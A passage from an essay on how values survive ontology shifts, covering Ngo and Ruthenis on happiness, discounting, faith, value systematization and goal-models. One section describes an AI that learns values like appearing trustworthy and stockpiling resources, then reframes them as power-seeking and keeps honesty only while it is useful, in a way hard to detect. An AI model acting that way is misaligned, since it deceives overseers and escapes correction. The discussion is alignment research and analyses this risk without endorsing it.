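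This is a different and more radical argument. A trade-off between happiness and accuracy presupposes that happiness exists, so the example of the buns doesn't show that it doesn't. At most, the example shows that one scientific candidate for happiness is a strange thing to value, and a person could just as well conclude that the candidate isn't happiness.

The clarification did not persuade the commenter either. They answered that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, is "an honest ingredient in useful models" of human beings at some level of abstraction. In their view, future decision-makers who declare that happiness isn't real have only chosen models of people that leave it out. The commenter does not want anyone to model them that way, and calls this a meta-preference, a preference about what should count as their preferences. They also hold that nobody can represent human preferences without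 some model of the world, so there is no neutral model that could justify rejecting the human one.

The point about levels of abstraction is strong. Economists did not have to give up the law of comparative advantage when physicists replaced Newton's mechanics with relativity, and psychology may be just as well insulated from such changes. The appeal to a meta-preference is weaker. It gives other people a reason not to impose a model on the commenter, but it wouldn't help someone who had studied their own mind and no longer knew what "happiness" referred to. Such a person might find several things where they used to see one. Ngo notes in *Science-informed normativity* that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky similarly helped show that people have different types of beliefs. People still value true beliefs, though, and they might still value pleasure, contentment and relief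 from craving after learning that "happiness" covers several things.

The same disagreement arises over how an AI should learn human values. One view is that it should identify the concepts people use, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and then use the adjusted concepts. Someone can want more tables or more happiness even if neither is part of fundamental physics. Opponents think a more capable AI should use its own, better concepts, and some would think an AI was stupid if it relied on a notion like happiness. The first view seems right about whose values are at stake, but it is still difficult to decide how to adjust the concepts. A concept such as "tree" probably has an obvious counterpart in most detailed models of the world, but a counterpart to happiness is harder to identify, and people might endorse several adjustments that lead to different futures.

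### A thousand years of compound interest

A discount rate is the rate at which a benefit counts for less with each year of waiting. In *Science-informed normativity*, Ngo imagines two people who care only about their wealth, one with a discount rate one percentage point higher than the other's. The impatient one spends more and saves less. If the patient one's fortune therefore gains 1% a year on the other's, the ratio between them grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 100 years, 145 in 500 and 21,000 in 1,000. Ngo rounds the first figure to two and the last to 20,000. He thinks it is easy to shrug off the result after a century. After a millennium, he says, a person motivated by wealth would have to be much more unreasonable to keep discounting so heavily.

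But the impatient person's extra discounting makes wealth in a thousand years count for 21,000 times less than it does for the patient person, which exactly cancels the difference in the size of their fortunes. The impatient person also had the pleasure of spending the money early. Their discount rate is constant, so their preferences are consistent over time and nobody can exploit them through a cycle of trades. The calculation shows that the patient person will own nearly everything, which matters a great deal for whose values shape the future, but it doesn't show that the impatient person made a mistake by their own standards.

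Ngo has a stronger case about the reasons people have for discounting. Much of it is a response to uncertainty, since a distant benefit may never arrive, and this reason weakens as the future becomes more predictable. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, doubts that time itself is a further reason to discount. If the whole universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and then carried on without anyone noticing, hardly anyone would think this a reason not to buy their partner a birthday gift for "tomorrow". Yet someone who discounted goods by 0.01% a year would have to value the gift almost a tenth less. At the same rate, our interests would be more than 10⁴³ times as important as those of people alive in a million years.

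The commenter who loves singers gives a different reason for caring more about the near future, "causal proximity, not causal certainty", and says they would do so even if they could be sure of their effects. This preference makes more sense in the frozen universe than a preference about time does, because the freeze adds a thousand years but no further steps between buying the present and giving it. It would also still make sense if we could predict perfectly, because a forecast can make a distant event certain without making it causally closer.

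Riedener considers how large a discount kinship, gratitude and friendship can justify, and finds it too small to settle what we owe the far future. A descendant in a million years is no more distant from us in these respects than an unrelated stranger today, and most people think strangers today matter considerably. If a stranger counted for only a thousandth as much as a friend, a quadrillion strangers would still count for as much as a trillion friends. The commenter would go further and give very distant events no weight, however large they were. That is a possible value, but closeness to particular people doesn't explain it.

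The commenter's concern for others also depends on identity. The commenter cares a great deal about the people they love and only a little about people extremely like them in the far future, but says they would truly care if these were the same people. If minds can be copied, there may be no fact about whether a future person is the loved one or only someone extremely similar.

Riedener's own reasons for caring less about far future people are twofold. The first is that we can't genuinely appreciate what will be good in their lives, which makes equal concern for them inauthentic. The second is that helping them adds less meaning to our own lives. In giving the first reason, Riedener assumes that their lives will be radically different from ours in ways we can't foresee, and imagines people for whom courage and compassion have become pointless, and who enjoy performances by moving magnets.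 Better concepts might let us understand such lives, which would weaken the first reason.

### What people might value instead

Ngo ends the post by asking how future values might develop, and the cases above are compatible with very different outcomes. Perhaps some core notion of flourishing is so fundamental that any good account of minds would still include it, much as physics still includes temperature. Copying would then make it harder to say who flourishes, but wouldn't change what flourishing is. Nobody has shown that flourishing is that fundamental, but happiness is useful in models of people, which is some evidence for it.

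People might also keep values they know to be incoherent. Ana could go on treating deletion as death while admitting she can't say why. How long this would last depends on competition. If such values reduced their holders' annual growth in wealth by one percentage point, a group that began with half of the world's wealth would hold about 1/21,000 of it after a thousand years. In *Science-informed normativity*, Ngo allows that selection might remove such values in this way, but he also thinks a civilisation could centralise its decisions enough to be steered by arguments instead.

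Under strong selection, people might come to value creating as many similar minds as possible. Someone could also reach this value by reflecting on what their inherited drives were for, since copying oneself is a fairly direct modern version of genetic success. Shulman and Bostrom describe how wages could fall below what a human needs to live if owners keep making digital minds until another one earns no more than it costs to run. The commenter who raised the Malthusian future would see this as a reason to prevent that future, not to adopt its values.

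Or people might care most about large and complex wholes, such as the survival of humanity, and less about what happens to any individual. Kowalczyk's arguments allow this, because they rule out only the importance of how experiences divide into lives. Humanity could survive even if nobody could say which of its members was Ana. But "humanity" is also vague. Riedener calls our distant descendants people while allowing that they may be cyborgs or AIs. Anyone who valued humanity's survival would have to decide whether a world of such descendants counted as survival or extinction.

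## Does an ontology shift change a value, or only its description?

Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, replied to the July post that ontology shifts do not harm our values. When people stopped believing in immortal souls and came to see human beings as collections of atoms, they still cared about one another and only changed how they described what they cared about. Ruthenis concluded that "(real) values are actually fully robust to ontology shifts", and suggested that this robustness might even be what defines a value. On that view, a value that seems to dissolve had been described wrongly.

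### The missing cake

Ngo gave faith in God as an example of a value that is hard to endorse after a change in beliefs. Ruthenis saw three possibilities, and no terminal value changes in any of them. The believer may value faith for its own sake, and will then always refuse to change their mind. They may have valued something that came with faith, such as a sense of spiritual purpose, and can now pursue it directly. Or they may have valued something like an accurate picture of reality, and thought that God was part of it.

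Ruthenis compared the former believer to a boy who comes home from school looking forward to a cake his mother promised to bake, but she was too busy to make it. The boy is disappointed, but he still values cake and may bake one himself. Similarly, a former believer would still value God if God existed. The world has turned out worse than they thought, and they will look for other things in it to care about.

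A commenter objected that God is supposed to make other things good, whereas nobody thinks this of a cake. For example, a woman might fast on Fridays and give a tenth of her income to the poor, both because God commands it. Ruthenis answered that values of this kind are instrumental, since she holds them only because God says to. But then her terminal value is obedience to God, which gives her no reason to do anything in a world without God. If she loses her faith, stops fasting and keeps giving, Ruthenis has to say that she cared about the poor directly all along. That may be true, and a friend could have tested it while she still believed by asking whether she would stop giving if God told her to. If she sincerely said yes, the poor seem to have begun to matter to her for their own sake only when she lost her faith.

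In another reply, a commenter imagined a robot that values only pleasant experiences and then learns that no being in its universe has experiences or could have them. Ruthenis accepted that the universe is worthless to this robot and saw no problem with that. The robot's utility function is intact, but it assigns zero to every state and every action, so the robot has no reason to choose one action over another. The same commenter denied that theists are like the robot, because a theist's concept of a world already includes God. A godless world would then be like the new states in de Blanc's mapping before anyone has translated them, when the old function assigns them no value at all.

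The cake comparison also applies only to values whose object is missing, and in most of Ngo's examples nothing is missing. Bets turn out to be everywhere, and Ana's office fills with people who remember being Ana. A closer comparison would be a boy who comes home to a scone, a cheesecake and a loaf of banana bread, and has to decide which of them, if any, is the cake he was looking forward to, when his love of cake may not settle the question.

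Another commenter doubted that God's absence from physical reality should matter to a believer. Mathematicians can care about strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite numbers too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations, without expecting to find any in the physical world. A person could likewise keep God at the centre of their thinking as an idea while admitting that God doesn't physically exist. This works for someone who values contemplating God, but it is little help to a father who prays for his sick daughter because he wants somebody to answer.

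### True by definition

The commenter who discussed the robot also argued that a believer and the later apostate are the same person but different agents. Devout people often can't imagine losing their faith, and would not accept the apostate as a legitimate heir. In the same way, people with a different concept of "human" replaced the medieval people who valued humans as bearers of souls, without anyone persuading the medieval people that they were wrong. Ruthenis suspected that religions encourage believers to think of apostasy as death because this keeps them in the faith, and pointed out that the apostate may later deny that anyone died.

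Ruthenis also described terminal values in a way that could be tested. In this account, terminal values guide how a person rebuilds their outlook during a crisis of faith, and are the main predictor of what they pursue afterwards. If a psychologist could list in advance what believers would still want after losing their faith, that would be good evidence of a stable layer of values beneath the faith.

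But Ruthenis's answer to another thought experiment makes the view hard to refute. In it, someone learns that their unconscious terminal goal has always been to cause everyone's death, and that they can prevent this only by jumping out of a window. Ruthenis expected to jump, but said that jumping would be the wrong action, the product of bad heuristics and biases. So a conviction that someone would die for can count as a bias, while a goal that horrifies them counts as their real value. A defender of the view can then explain any change of heart as the discovery of a value that was there all along.

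Defining real values as the robust ones, those that fit into better ontologies, therefore doesn't answer Ngo. He asked how many of the things people care about will fit. Under this definition, the question becomes how many of people's supposed values are real, and he can worry just as much that the answer is "not many". The definition also assumes that there is one right way to restate each value. If the anti-realist in *Science-informed normativity* is right, there are many, and several incompatible later values may have an equal claim to be what a person really valued.

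One commenter argued that because rationality is about winning, people can refuse to change their ontology whenever the change would lower their expected value. Someone replied that this could work for an agent that plans entirely around what it cares about, even if that gets it destroyed in physical reality. But in most minds beliefs serve many purposes, and adopting one because it is convenient may break the mind's ability to think. A town council that rejected germ theory out of attachment to miasma would also be giving up clean water. At least if it still cared about health, the council would lose by its own standards, unlike Ngo's unreasonable agent, who admits that souls aren't real and values them anyway.

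### From honesty to welfare

Ngo's later account explains how values could change even in someone who wants to keep them. In October 2023 he introduced the idea of value systematization, in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) compares this to physicists coming to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. After such a change, someone who valued honesty for its own sake might see it as good only for its effects and start lying whenever it is useful.

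Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving one's existing values and goals. Suppose a doctor values honesty and kindness, and a hundred patients ask about their prospects. In 90 cases both values recommend the same answer, but in the other ten they conflict and she has no rule for choosing. She then comes to see both as ways of promoting her patients' welfare. This settles the ten hard cases, but it also changes her answer in five of the easy ones, where she now exaggerates the danger because frightened patients are more likely to take their pills. Keeping her old values would have preserved those five answers but left the ten conflicts unresolved.

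Ngo thinks people systematize their morals far more than their other preferences. Hardly anyone feels a need to systematize their taste in food. One commenter asked why gaps are a problem, since people often follow whichever intuition feels stronger at the moment. Another thought a person could handle conflicts by adding exceptions, much as chess players' rules become more detailed and less explicit as the players improve. The doctor could decide case by case and end up with more complicated values. The first commenter also suggested that moral philosophers may compete for status by producing simple theories that fit many intuitions. If that is the main reason people simplify their values, we have little reason to expect an AI to do the same.

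Ngo has other reasons to expect it of AIs. Training a neural network favours simple solutions that generalise well, and developers add techniques that strengthen this tendency. He expects an advanced AI to learn a mixture of values early in training, because each is connected to behaviour that earned a reward. Some will be welcome, such as obedience and honesty. The AI will learn others, such as appearing trustworthy or stockpiling resources, because people rewarded them by mistake or wanted them only in some situations. At first the mixture should be fairly safe, since seizing power would conflict with many of the AI's values.

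The danger comes when the AI simplifies its mixture of values. It might come to treat curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of collecting resources as special cases of gaining power over the world. It could then stop valuing honesty for its own sake and, like the utilitarian, practise it only while it is useful. Its behaviour might hardly change at first, which would make the shift difficult to detect. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well and thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

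Systematization could also help. An AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. Ngo also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. An AI that wants resources, but trains only where money is the sole resource, may end up wanting just money. If a harmful ambition rarely affects what an AI does, training might likewise remove it and leave the AI motivated directly by human values. Ngo agrees that this is very speculative, and he doesn't estimate which process would prevail.

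How simple a value is depends on the concepts an agent already uses. Ngo remarks that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. This connects the 2023 account to the July post, because an agent that no longer uses a concept to understand the world has to keep it just for the sake of the value. The pressure towards simplicity is therefore strongest on values whose concepts have lost their other uses in an ontology shift. But Ngo also expects even a superintelligence to use concepts at many scales, as people do, and thinks that human flourishing might be almost as simple in those concepts as power. This makes the outlook for human values somewhat better than it seemed in 2022, and his list of core human values now includes happiness, the concept he had doubted.

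### Alice, Bob and the gear

Ruthenis objected that an agent has no reason to replace its values with a simpler one that sums them up, and that what looks like systematization is usually translation between levels of description. An agent models the world at several levels, from individual people up to whole economies, and works out what its values imply at each. The value of a high-level state is the probability-weighted average of the values of the low-level states it might contain. De Blanc's mapping uses the same kind of average, but here the agent keeps both levels instead of replacing one with the other.

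Suppose an agent cares only about Alice and Bob, and assigns a value of 1 to each of them being happy. In a growing economy Alice has a 0.8 chance of being happy and Bob 0.7, so growth is worth 1.5. In a slump their chances are 0.5 and 0.4, so a slump is worth 0.9. The agent therefore campaigns for growth, and may appear to care about people in general. Then someone proposes a plan that would bring growth by closing Bob's factory, which would leave Alice's chance at 0.8 and cut Bob's to zero. The agent opposes the plan because it is worth only 0.8, less than a slump. An agent that had come to value growth itself would support it. Ruthenis thinks people sometimes do come to value growth this way, but only because they reason about economies so often that they forget why they cared.

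Ngo replied that the lower level doesn't always stay the same. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with theology, that animals were well fitted to their surroundings. Besides summarising this idea, Darwin's theory showed that it had never been clear, and changed it. Ruthenis considered this an ontological crisis rather than a translation. Someone who wants a certain gear to turn once a minute will still want that after learning what the rest of the machine does, provided their model of the gear was right.

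Ngo then pointed out that relativity changes what "a minute" means, and that a person might discover they had cared about whichever gear drives the piston. Ruthenis counted the relativity case as a change in the world-model and the gear case as learning about one's own values. Ngo's best case was a gear that repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms. No clear line separates this gear from another one, but "the gear that drives the piston" still has a simple definition. A person who wants a clear preference therefore has a reason to switch from "this gear" to "the gear that drives the piston", even though the original description was never false.

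Ngo and Ruthenis agree that an agent with a perfect world-model would translate its values up and down without changing them. But Ngo says every agent's ontology is incomplete. He expects any agent to systematize its values if it wants clear preferences over a wide range of situations, or if it values simplicity. Ruthenis answered that a taste for simplicity would have to outweigh the values it simplifies, and noted that having no values would be simplest. He doubts that most changes in values are like leaving a difficult partner for someone easier, though people sometimes do that.

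Ruthenis seems right that a broader view alone need not alter a value. But this claim is narrower than the one Ruthenis made in 2022, because it excludes cases where the agent's concepts were wrong or incomplete, and the July post was about those cases.

### Carrying a goal across

For an AI, the question is whether its goal will still refer to the same thing after its picture of the world improves. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers this problem central to AI alignment. In his view, an AI's world-model changes as it gains capability, so a goal still defined in the old model can go wrong just as the AI becomes more powerful. Some extensions of a concept are trivial, since a car in a slightly different colour is still a car, but after an extreme ontology change it may be very unclear what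 to do.

When an AI's picture of the world changes, its goal may not match any of the new concepts. An AI that values warmth might learn that there are only moving particles and conclude that warmth was never real. A LessWrong commenter who raised this case guessed that a sufficiently smart and reflective AI would notice the connection between warmth and particles by itself, but might already have lost the value by then. The goal can also be matched to the wrong concept. If the AI identifies warmth with the average energy of the air molecules in a house, it could keep the air at the right temperature with a strong fan that leaves the people inside cold.

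The dispute continued in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong on 30 April 2026. It concerns the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. The usual illustration is a superintelligence that wants only paperclips. The essay argues that such a mind is possible but that training and competition are unlikely to produce one, because it would have to keep translating between basic physics and an everyday notion of bent wire. This would put it at a disadvantage to rivals that valued intelligence itself.

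One commenter was surprised that anyone thought it was hard to keep goals through an ontology shift, since humans do it "super easily". The commenter said that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or give up sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. Another replied that losing belief in an all-powerful creator can certainly change a person's goals. The essay's author objected that a college course doesn't make students orders of magnitude smarter. The first commenter answered that greater intelligence must then be what changes goals, and the ontology shift is only a side effect.

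That doesn't follow, because shifts differ in which concepts they affect. Quantum mechanics doesn't change the concept of a painting, but atheism removes the God a believer was trying to please. The students are also weak evidence about machines because, if Dai is right, they never really switched models, and an AI might.

The argument about the effort of translation is also doubtful. In *Value systematization*, Ngo points out that a utilitarian can store and reuse useful subgoals instead of calculating everything from first principles. A paperclip maximiser could likewise work out once that it needs steel and energy, and spend the next thousand years collecting them. It would have to settle the hard questions about what counts as a paperclip only when it began making them. The essay says that models which preserved their literal training targets across major ontology shifts would count against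 the argument, but it cites no experiment that tests this.

Expected utility theory separates goals from beliefs, but Ngo's recent work treats them as more alike. He argues that agents use the same concepts for both, so both change when the concepts do. In February, *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposed that a goal is the same kind of thing as a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits that he doesn't know what a world-model is. A utility function typically scores every possible world by a few simple features, whereas a goal-model describes one ideal in detail, such as a great cathedral and how its parts fit together. It may give no meaningful score to a cathedral that falls far short of that ideal.

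A commenter suggested that agents need something like this to handle ontological crises in general, because a goal with internal structure gives them more to work with when something important turns out not to exist. Suppose an architect stops believing in God when a cathedral is half built. If the goal was only a number measuring God's glory, the architect has no reason to continue. But if the architect also wanted light in the choir and a hall large enough for the whole town, those are still reasons to finish the building. Another architect with the same plans might decide that without God the stone would be better used for a hospital.
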